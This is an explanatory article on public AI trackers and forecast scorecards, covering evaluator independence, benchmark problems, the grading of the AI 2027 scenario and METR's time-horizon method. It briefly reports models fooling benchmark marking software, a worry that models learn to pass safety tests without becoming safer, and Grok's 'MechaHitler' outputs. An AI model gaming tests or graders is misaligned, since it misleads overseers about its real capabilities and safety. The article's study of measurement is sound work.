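# AI forecasting trackers and public dashboards as independent measures of frontier progress

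## What AI trackers measure and what independence means

An AI tracker is a regularly updated public record that measures AI systems, forecasts or the conduct of AI companies against stated criteria. A dashboard shows such a record visually, usually as a chart or a ranked table on a website. Most trackers cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Research nonprofits run some trackers, and individuals run others in their spare time.

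AI trackers use four main kinds of measures. Capability measures show what models can do. In *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, says it tests new models itself and keeps databases on the chips, data centers and computing power behind them. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

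Forecast scorecards grade past predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss in the following edition. Other scorecards track the predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025.

Forecast aggregates pool many people's expectations about future events. Anyone can submit a prediction on the website Metaculus, which combines the submissions into a consensus forecast. The site also scores participants on accuracy, which gives them a reason to return and update their forecasts, as The Decoder explained in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

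Conduct trackers record what AI companies do and what they promise. *Frontier Watch* monitors six AI companies for changes to their terms, privacy rules and data practices, and explains the changes in plain language. One write-up traced how the six had come to rely on just two vendors to check users' identity and age. Other conduct trackers compare successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

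### Why outsiders keep their own records

Frontier companies hold most of the information that a tracker needs. Testing a model properly takes data, logs and access to the model itself. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that control of these lets the companies largely dictate the terms of testing. The companies influence what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public can read.

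Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is a good example. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems. All 35 systems with publicly released weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Outsiders have to guess the missing figures. For instance, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, speculates that training took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, based only on the company's overall supply of computing power.

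Companies publish their own test results, but these tend to be flattering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research reporting that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. That is a good reason to want a second measurement from someone else. Outside evaluators still need access to the model, though, and they usually get it from the company.

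### Five kinds of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation by evaluators' freedom to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions but not others. For public trackers, it helps to divide independence into five parts.

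| Independence of | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Money | Who pays for the tracker? |
| Access | Who can withdraw the model or the data? |
| Evidence | Do the numbers originate with the company under measurement, or with another tracker? |
| Grading | Does the forecaster or the company score itself? |
| Publication | Who can cut the report before the public sees it? |

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, publishes a widely used chart of their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time. METR is funded by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies. But the companies give it model access and "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small units of text by which they meter and charge for use), and METR could lose both even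 if it kept all its donors.

Adan and colleagues make the same distinction in their coding scheme. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. They found a similar division of labor in a 2025 joint exercise between government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

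According to *Our funding*, Epoch AI has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as government bodies and investment firms. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. That protects publication, at least in principle, but doesn't remove the financial tie.

A tracker with no ties to any company can still lack independent evidence, which is easy to overlook. The person behind *AI 2027 Tracker*, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg, has no affiliation with the scenario's authors. Yet the tracker's judgements rely partly on METR's measurements and on grades that the scenario's authors gave themselves, so agreement among all three is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. Evidence can also come from the company being measured. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility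 that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise index scores that rely on them relative to results from Epoch's own tests.

Self-grading matters most where a verdict takes judgement. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only hits count, 57% with half credit for partials and 67% with full credit. For the ten forecasts from 2025, with two hits and five partials, the score ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how partials are counted. The report acknowledges the problem, tells readers to be suspicious of partials and prints a justification beside each verdict. Readers can therefore dispute a grade, which is useful, but the first and most visible verdict still comes from the people who made the forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is likewise the AI Futures Project's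 assessment of its own scenario.

Evaluators with the deepest access tend to have the least freedom to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not make all safety-relevant information public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The agreement therefore let Anthropic redact non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that material had been removed. This falls short of the standard in *Embedded Assessments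 for Frontier AI* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. Without the agreement, however, METR would probably not have seen the evidence at all.

A tracker can take no company money and still not be neutral. METR's mission statement includes the view that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that concern is presumably part of why its founders and donors set it up. The maintainer of *AI 2027 Tracker* hopes to create "a sense of urgency" about safety. Epoch AI says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, reports that its staff disagree on the question, and does no lobbying. But it depends heavily on one donor, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which supplied about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in larger donations for which Epoch lists an amount. It also holds some AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified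 portfolio. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture", and the ideological kind is as much a risk for the companies' critics as for their supporters.

None of this shows that any of these groups has distorted a result. Disclosure helps, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that professional auditors have public registers of conflicts of interest, along with waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would rule out much of the expertise. A tracker can also reduce the influence of its keeper's opinions by defining its criteria so precisely that someone with the opposite opinion would have to record the same result.

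### Making a claim checkable

An indicator is an observable quantity or event used as evidence of something nobody can observe directly, such as general capability. A falsifiable indicator has a date, a threshold, a named source and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a miss.

Take the claim that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, will "become useful". Almost anything that happens could bear this out. To test it, a forecaster has to choose some observable stand-in for usefulness and then close the exits one by one. A checkable version might read:

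> By 31 December 2027, an AI agent on public sale will complete at least 90% of the tasks in version 2 of a named software benchmark, according to the benchmark maintainers' results page. If the page shows no such result at the end of that day, or no longer exists, the forecast has missed.

The sentence about the missing page matters because forecasts often go wrong when the source disappears or changes its method and each side picks the reading it likes. The new claim is also much narrower than the old one. An agent could score above 90% and still be unhelpful in an office, so the date and threshold cannot settle whether the benchmark is good evidence of usefulness.

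The *State of AI Report* comes close to this standard. It requires a named event, a threshold and a deadline for each prediction, and it never edits the wording afterwards. Under a strict deadline, a prediction can count as a miss even if it comes true later. In 2023 the report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later it marked the prediction a miss, although it came true after the deadline. The *AI 2027* scenario also clearly missed a dated forecast. It predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. "Mid-2025" is not an exact deadline, but the gap was wide enough to count the forecast as a miss anyway.

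*Frontier Watch*, by contrast, publishes a "Singularity Index", a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the fraction of the distance to superintelligence that AI has covered. The maintainer bases it on observable signals and structured expert judgement. Since nobody can measure the whole distance, no event could show that a reading of 0.6 should have been 0.4. The index may still be an honest summary of the maintainer's opinion.

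A further difficulty for conduct trackers is that companies choose how to word their own promises. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was on METR's staff but writing in a personal capacity, observes that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. An outsider can establish that a company deleted a sentence from its policy on a certain day, but it is much harder to establish that the company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

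### What a score depends on

Even a plain statement such as "this model scores 75%" leaves out most of what produced the number. Costa sets out the missing parts in an equation, which in words comes to this:

**score = f(model, benchmark, version, prompting and tools, compute budget, judge, date) + error**

Here *f* stands for the whole process of taking the test, and the error term covers chance variation between runs. The equation serves as a list of things to hold constant before comparing two scores. Costa does not try to estimate *f*.

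Prompting is the wording of the instructions, and tools are software the model may use, such as a program for running code. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that developers often report scores with nonstandard prompting, which makes those scores hard to compare with others. The compute budget is how much computation the model may use to answer, including how many attempts it gets. A fixed budget can understate a model's abilities and can change how models rank. The judge is the person or program that marks the answers. For open-ended tasks the judge is often another language model, and Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores when researchers changed the judge. The date matters because companies can change the system behind a product's name.

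Suppose a tracker shows 60% for last year's model and 75% for this year's, but only the newer model was allowed to run code and try every task five times. The fifteen-point gain then combines progress in the model with easier test conditions, and readers can't separate the two from the chart alone.

### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. If two models get 98 and 99 questions right out of 100, they differ by only one question, and the answer key may be wrong on a couple. A chart of the scores then goes flat even if the models continue to improve.

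Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on large parts of the public internet, which contains benchmarks and discussions of them. Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them.

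Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. In a well-known example, Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by public vote. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model the company released, so the votes, though real, were weak evidence about the product people could use. Cotra has a similar worry about safety tests, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the tests.

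Testers usually respond to all three problems by writing new questions. This changes the "version" term in Costa's equation and breaks the comparison with earlier years unless they also run a good number of models on both the old and new questions. Without that overlap, a jump in the chart at the changeover could come from either the models or the questions.

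## Scoring the AI 2027 scenario against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own coding and then its own research. During 2027 its systems go from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best people at every intellectual task. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races ahead. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they included enough dates and figures for others to check their predictions.

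AI 2027 was updated in November 2025 to clarify that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Their median forecasts were somewhat later, meaning they thought it more likely than not to arrive after 2027. This affects what counts as a miss, because progress a little slower than the scenario is roughly what they expected.

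The AI Futures Project, the authors' organization, estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. About a year after the scenario's publication, the unaffiliated *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Its maintainer called this broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but that figure measures speed, not the share of predictions that held up. If everything moved at exactly 65% of the predicted speed, every dated prediction would come true late, and a strict grader would mark them all as misses.

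### The pace multiplier

The authors' grading rests on a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. For a single milestone it comes to this:

**pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed ÷ time events took**

A result of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half speed.

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure by October. Counting in whole months from April, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

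The authors' own figure for valuation was 44%. The gap comes from the choice of days within each month. Counting from 3 April, 1 June is 59 days away, 30 June is 88 and 1 October is 181. Dividing the June counts by 181 gives a range of 33% to 49%, and a date in late June gives 44%. The authors list every quantitative prediction and its resolution in a public spreadsheet, so readers can redo these calculations.

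The same delay lowers the score of a near-term prediction more than that of a later one. A milestone due in four months that arrives a month late scores 0.8, while one due in twenty months with the same delay scores 0.95. The February grading covered only predictions for 2025, so a difference of a few weeks could change its result considerably.

When events haven't yet reached a milestone, the method also needs an assumption about the pace of progress toward it. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, but the best score had risen only from 72% to 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or about a fifth of the way if progress is linear, though benchmark scores seldom rise in straight lines. Forecasters in a separate survey on AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Their prediction for the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was 81%.

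The authors also use the multiplier to adjust the dates for the rest of the scenario. The scenario's takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, occupies 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the range the authors published. This assumes a constant ratio, which they didn't expect because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow. After allowing for that, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

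### How fifteen predictions become one number

The February grading covered fifteen quantitative predictions. The authors sorted them into categories, scored each category and combined the scores, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. Without the categories, the mean across the fifteen predictions is 75% and the median is 84%.

Most of the difference comes from computing power, which was the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions and grew mostly on pace. Compute gets 47% of the weight when each prediction counts equally, but it would get 20% with, for example, five equally weighted categories. The compute predictions affect the median even more, because the median is the eighth of the fifteen values in order and seven of those values come from this mostly successful group.

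The authors had a sensible reason to prefer the category method. They did not see compute as central, since their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and they can track capability directly. They also published the higher figures and chose the less flattering number as their headline. But they had moved their own forecasts later during 2025, so the lower number agreed with what they had come to believe. Readers can't tell whether the authors chose the weights before or after seeing the scores.

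A category's average score can also hide large differences between its components. The financial score of 80% is the average of valuation and revenue. If valuation was at 44%, revenue must have been at about 116%, which fits with OpenAI's annualized revenue reaching roughly $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion.

Growth in coding time horizons can be compared with two trajectories from the AI 2027 forecasters. METR's measure at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. But the graph they originally shared contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The first figure tests what the model implied, but someone who wants to know how far to trust a published forecast should probably use the second, which tests what the forecasters told the public.

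### Verdicts without numbers

Much of *AI 2027* isn't numerical, and the authors judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. Some of these were unlikely to be wrong. For example, the scenario describes in detail how OpenBrain trains a model to follow a written specification of its behavior, which the authors conceded was an easy prediction and already true when they published.

Other verdicts took more judgement. The scenario predicted that deployed AI systems would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted only some of this behavior, and the graders left open whether it counted against the prediction. They were firmer about OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which the scenario had put at three to nine months.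 They estimated that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found the prediction about personal-assistant agents "panning out". It suggested that the scenario had understated how much programmers would already be using agents, but noted that the scenario made no specific claim about this. Without a specific claim, the prediction can't be marked wrong even if it was too low.

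### Fifty-three predictions and six statuses

The *AI 2027 Tracker* covers both numerical and qualitative claims. Its maintainer extracted 53 predictions and gave each one a page with the original claim, evidence for and against, links to primary sources and a note on what would change the verdict. AI agents look for new evidence and draft updates, at first monthly and now weekly, and the maintainer approves every change of status by hand. This makes the job manageable for one person, but a maintainer who relies on agents to find evidence may never learn what they missed.

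About a year after the scenario came out, the statuses stood as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The maintainer added the first three rows and reported 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody could test yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Also leaving out those rated "emerging" gives 27 of 31, or 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 14 of 53, or 26%.

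All four percentages summarize the same verdicts. The 51% understates the scenario's accuracy because it counts predictions about late 2027 as failures already. The 87% overstates it by leaving out thirteen predictions that had some support but not enough for a firm verdict, which are probably weaker as a group than the ones that remain. The 61% seems best for a general reader, though ten of the 27 successes are only "on track".

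The maintainer chose how to divide the scenario into 53 predictions, and a sentence split into two predictions counts twice. The maintainer has asked readers to point out claims that were extracted or interpreted wrongly, which helps, but the percentages still depend on one person's reading of a long story.

A more serious problem is that none of the six statuses means "wrong". The worst is "behind", and a prediction that is behind can still catch up. SWE-bench scores appear to have crossed 85% about ten to twelve months later than the scenario predicted. The maintainer has described another target, a score of 65% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, as basically confirmed but late. With a strict deadline, both would count as permanent misses.

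An "on track" status can in principle be wrong, because it implies that the prediction will come true at about the right time. The tracker keeps a visible history of every page, so once the dates have passed, anyone could work out how reliable the label was by counting how many of the ten predictions marked "on track" in the table came true on time. This test only works for predictions with a clear date, and only if the reader uses the old status, since the current one may have changed.

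The "emerging" status is harder to refute. The maintainer requires explicit evidence before moving a prediction beyond it, so claims with some signs in their favor stay there. Because nothing forces a claim out of the category, a prediction could still be "emerging" in ten years without any event having contradicted the tracker.

The maintainer is stricter about evidence than the labels suggest. *AI 2027* predicted a particular score on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. No clean published result had reached it, and the maintainer declined to accept METR's time horizons as a substitute, although they were encouraging. The maintainer has also pointed out that several predictions about security and government came true early while many about capability ran late, a pattern that would not be visible in a single percentage. The main example of an early one is Anthropic's report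 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario's AI could do so. When a reader challenged the claim that capabilities were running late, the maintainer narrowed it to a few specific cases.

### Indicators that changed after the fact

The August grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a different set of predictions from the February one. The authors removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old, and left out a prediction about the computing power of China's leading AI company because they had too little data. They also split their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into two, one for publicly available models and one for models that companies use internally.

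Dropping old predictions is reasonable if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it can change the average even when nothing else has changed. If five predictions score 20, 60, 70, 80 and 95, their mean is 65, and dropping the first raises it to about 76. The SWE-bench prediction was among the scenario's clearest failures, so removing it would tend to raise the score, while removing compute predictions that were mostly on pace would tend to lower it. The net effect is unclear from the headline figures.

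The two headline figures are also not directly comparable, because February's 65% comes from one preferred method of combining scores, while August's 70–90% covers several choices of metrics and methods. Applying the same range of choices to February gives about 58–84%. That overlaps heavily with August's range, so much of the apparent jump from 65% disappears.

Some of the rise was probably real. By the spring of 2026, the authors judged that valuations had risen from 44% of the predicted pace to about the predicted pace, and that revenue had moved further ahead. To measure the change, they would need to grade one fixed set of predictions at both dates with the same weights. Without that, the two figures suggest that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario at both dates, but they don't establish how much it sped up in between.

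The worst score in February was for uplift, the authors' term for how much AI speeds up AI software research. Its pace was 17%. After publishing the scenario, the authors concluded that they had overestimated uplift at the start. METR had run a randomized trial in which early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower. By the end of 2025, the authors' estimate was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. The 17% therefore doesn't mean that AI provided only 17% of the predicted speedup, or that uplift grew at 17% of the predicted rate.

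A hypothetical example shows how this affects the multiplier. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI will speed up research by 15% in January and 40% in December, but new evidence puts the true figures at 5% and 18%. The speedup has more than tripled, which is faster growth than the scenario predicted. But 18% is only 3 points above the scenario's starting level, out of a predicted rise of 25 points, so the multiplier is only 0.12. The authors noted this difficulty and kept the low figure in their grading. They were right to keep it, since a forecast that starts from the wrong level is still wrong, but the growth rate should be reported beside it.

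The authors also doubted their measure of public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds, which produced their biggest predictive error. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey they had chosen showed no progress, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters have a motive to find fault with a measure they chose once its results contradict their prediction. They were right to report the error anyway. They could add a better survey for future predictions and still score the old prediction by the original one.

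The authors also checked the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring compute for them. They found no sign that this had happened.

### From time horizon to uplift and revenue

The authors have changed how they forecast as well as how they grade. Their AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. To produce a date, the model needs an anchor, a measurable quantity whose value at that milestone the authors can estimate.

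METR's time horizon was the main reference point at first. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still considered its trend the best single piece of evidence about coding automation (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo had just moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, for two reasons. Newer data implied faster growth, and he had lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

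Four months later, in the August update, Lifland and his co-authors gave most weight to a different anchor, uplift. They were no longer sure which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Researchers also disagreed about how sharply the time-horizon trend would bend upwards, and small differences in that bend lead to very different dates. Uplift has a clearer end point because an Automated Coder, by definition, makes programming much faster, and the authors could at least guess by how much.

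Their simple version of the uplift model has three inputs: the current uplift *u*, the uplift *U* that an Automated Coder would provide, and the time *d* it takes (uplift − 1) to double. Subtracting 1 leaves only the speed that AI adds.

**months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The added speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would arrive in spring 2028.

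The answer depends heavily on present uplift, and the evidence for it is poor. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. METR believed that its results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the other end, an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, the formula gives these dates:

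| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time has similar problems. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is the median for a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The authors adjusted this to about three and a half months because the newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The authors also acknowledged that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate uplift.

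Their third anchor is the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. They found that this revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

The new anchors are closer to what the authors want to know, but the evidence for them is less independent. METR measures time horizons itself, whereas the highest uplift estimates come from employees of a company that sells the tool, and revenue figures usually come from the companies too. The authors recognized part of this trade-off, listing measurability as the main advantage of time horizons over uplift.

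All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo noted that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and all three run through the same model. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. The authors said they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between the three anchors is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three groups of forecasters working separately would be.

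In August, the forecasters settled on predicting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Until then, they had not been clear about whether they meant this or what would actually happen. The change makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to refute. If an Automated Coder arrives late and governments have meanwhile restricted AI development, the forecasters could reasonably say that their condition was not met. They would need to say in advance how much of a slowdown would void a forecast.

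By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after the scenario's publication, that lead corresponds to a pace multiplier of about 1.26. A closely related measure had scored 0.17 in February.

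AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but the two figures also come from different sources and measure different things. The February score concerned software research, whereas METR's estimate covered Anthropic's AI progress as a whole. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The authors warned that they had published quickly and that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

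Under all of those conclusions, AI would now surpass human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's finding bears only on the automation of AI research. Whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else is a separate question, and people who expect slow progress often think that a shortage of data from other fields would hold it back. METR's estimate does not test that view. "Five months ahead" is therefore not a score for the whole scenario, since most of the scenario's disputed content lies beyond the automation of research.

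### A yearly record with fixed deadlines

The State of AI Report (2026) takes a simpler approach, grading its own forecasts once a year. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, leads the report. A member of the *AI 2027* team has financial interests too, and helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. But the State of AI Report makes forecasts about investment, and Benaich can profit from knowing that market well.

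The report's record so far shows little sign of an advantage in forecasting investment. In an analysis of its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct ones, the report scored 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on investment. There were only four investment forecasts, so judging one differently could change that score by 25 percentage points.

Fixed deadlines produce misses, which the *AI 2027 Tracker* lacks, but they also discard information. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. A pace multiplier would have recorded that the prediction came true late, while a strict hit rate treats it the same as one that never came true.

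Partial verdicts are supposed to soften this, and the State of AI Report has begun to use them more often. They made up 8 of its 59 verdicts on forecasts from 2018 to 2024, but 5 of the 10 on those from 2025. The report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold. One 2025 forecast was that opposition to data centers would become a campaign issue in the United States and affect the 2026 election results. The report graded it a partial because only the first part had come true. The harder part of a forecast is often what made it worth testing, so half credit may be generous when that part fails.

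The State of AI Report's definition allows a partial for the right trend through the wrong actor, but the report doesn't always apply it in its own favor. In 2024 it predicted that Apple's research would speed up interest in AI that runs on personal devices. It later described this as a clear case of the right trend with the wrong protagonist, but scored it a miss. In the same list, it scored a hit for predicting that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make a "meaningful dent" in Nvidia's position, although that prediction has no threshold and amounts to saying that nothing much will change. Given verdicts like these, a reader could reasonably move the total a few points in either direction.

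The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its 48% strict hit rate, because its predictions favor unusual events. That is fair, but it leaves readers with no other comparison. A 48% hit rate is extremely good for events with a 20% chance of happening and bad for events with an 80% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) solves this by stating odds in advance. For each of five kinds of task, it gives AI about an 80% chance of achieving one feat by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of achieving a harder one. If those odds are right, AI should achieve about four of the five easier feats and one of the five harder ones. Five of each is too few to prove much, but the forecast at least defines what would count as a surprisingly fast or slow year.

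### Choosing indicators in advance

A deadline and a threshold are not enough if the scorekeeper can later choose which predictions to count. The *AI 2027* gradings and the State of AI Report support some further rules:

- Publish the full list of predictions, their weights and the method of combining them before any results come in. If two methods are both defensible, report both every time.
- Record the value of each indicator on the day of the forecast. This exposes predictions that are already true, and it lets readers separate a wrong starting point from a wrong rate of growth.
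- Include a status that means "missed", and make every unresolved prediction expire into it. Record the eventual delay separately, so that a target reached eleven months late remains a miss but still contributes to an estimate of pace.
- Give the counts behind a percentage, including the predictions left out of it and the reason.
- Keep a replaced indicator running beside its successor for at least one more grading. If the two disagree, readers can then see how much of a change in the score comes from the switch.
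- Attach a probability to each prediction, and spell out any condition that would cancel it.

The drawback of these rules is that a list fixed in April 2025 would have tied the authors to SWE-bench and to a survey they came to distrust, and it would have left out the uplift surveys that now drive their forecasts. They could keep two lists, a frozen one for judging the old forecast and an open one for making the next. The frozen list would become less relevant every year, but its February and August scores would be comparable.

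It would also help to have a grader who had no part in the forecast and no reason to hope it comes true apply the rules. The authors could keep writing the scenarios, since they know best what they meant, and then give the grader the frozen list.

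## METR's time horizon chart

Until August 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters treated METR's time horizon as their main reference point, and much of the field still relies on it. METR's chart plots each model's horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, against its release date. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart, reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

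### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest more than a day. A task might be to look up a fact, write a function or train a program that sorts data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and software that marks the result as a success or a failure.

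About four people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. Some tasks have too few successes to calculate a mean this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used an expert's figure instead for 29% of its tasks.

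METR then runs each model six times on every task. Staff look for runs in which the model fooled the marking software instead of doing the work, and rescore them. Next, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length:

**log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(α − 1.39)/β</sup> minutes.

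Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6.

| Human time | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
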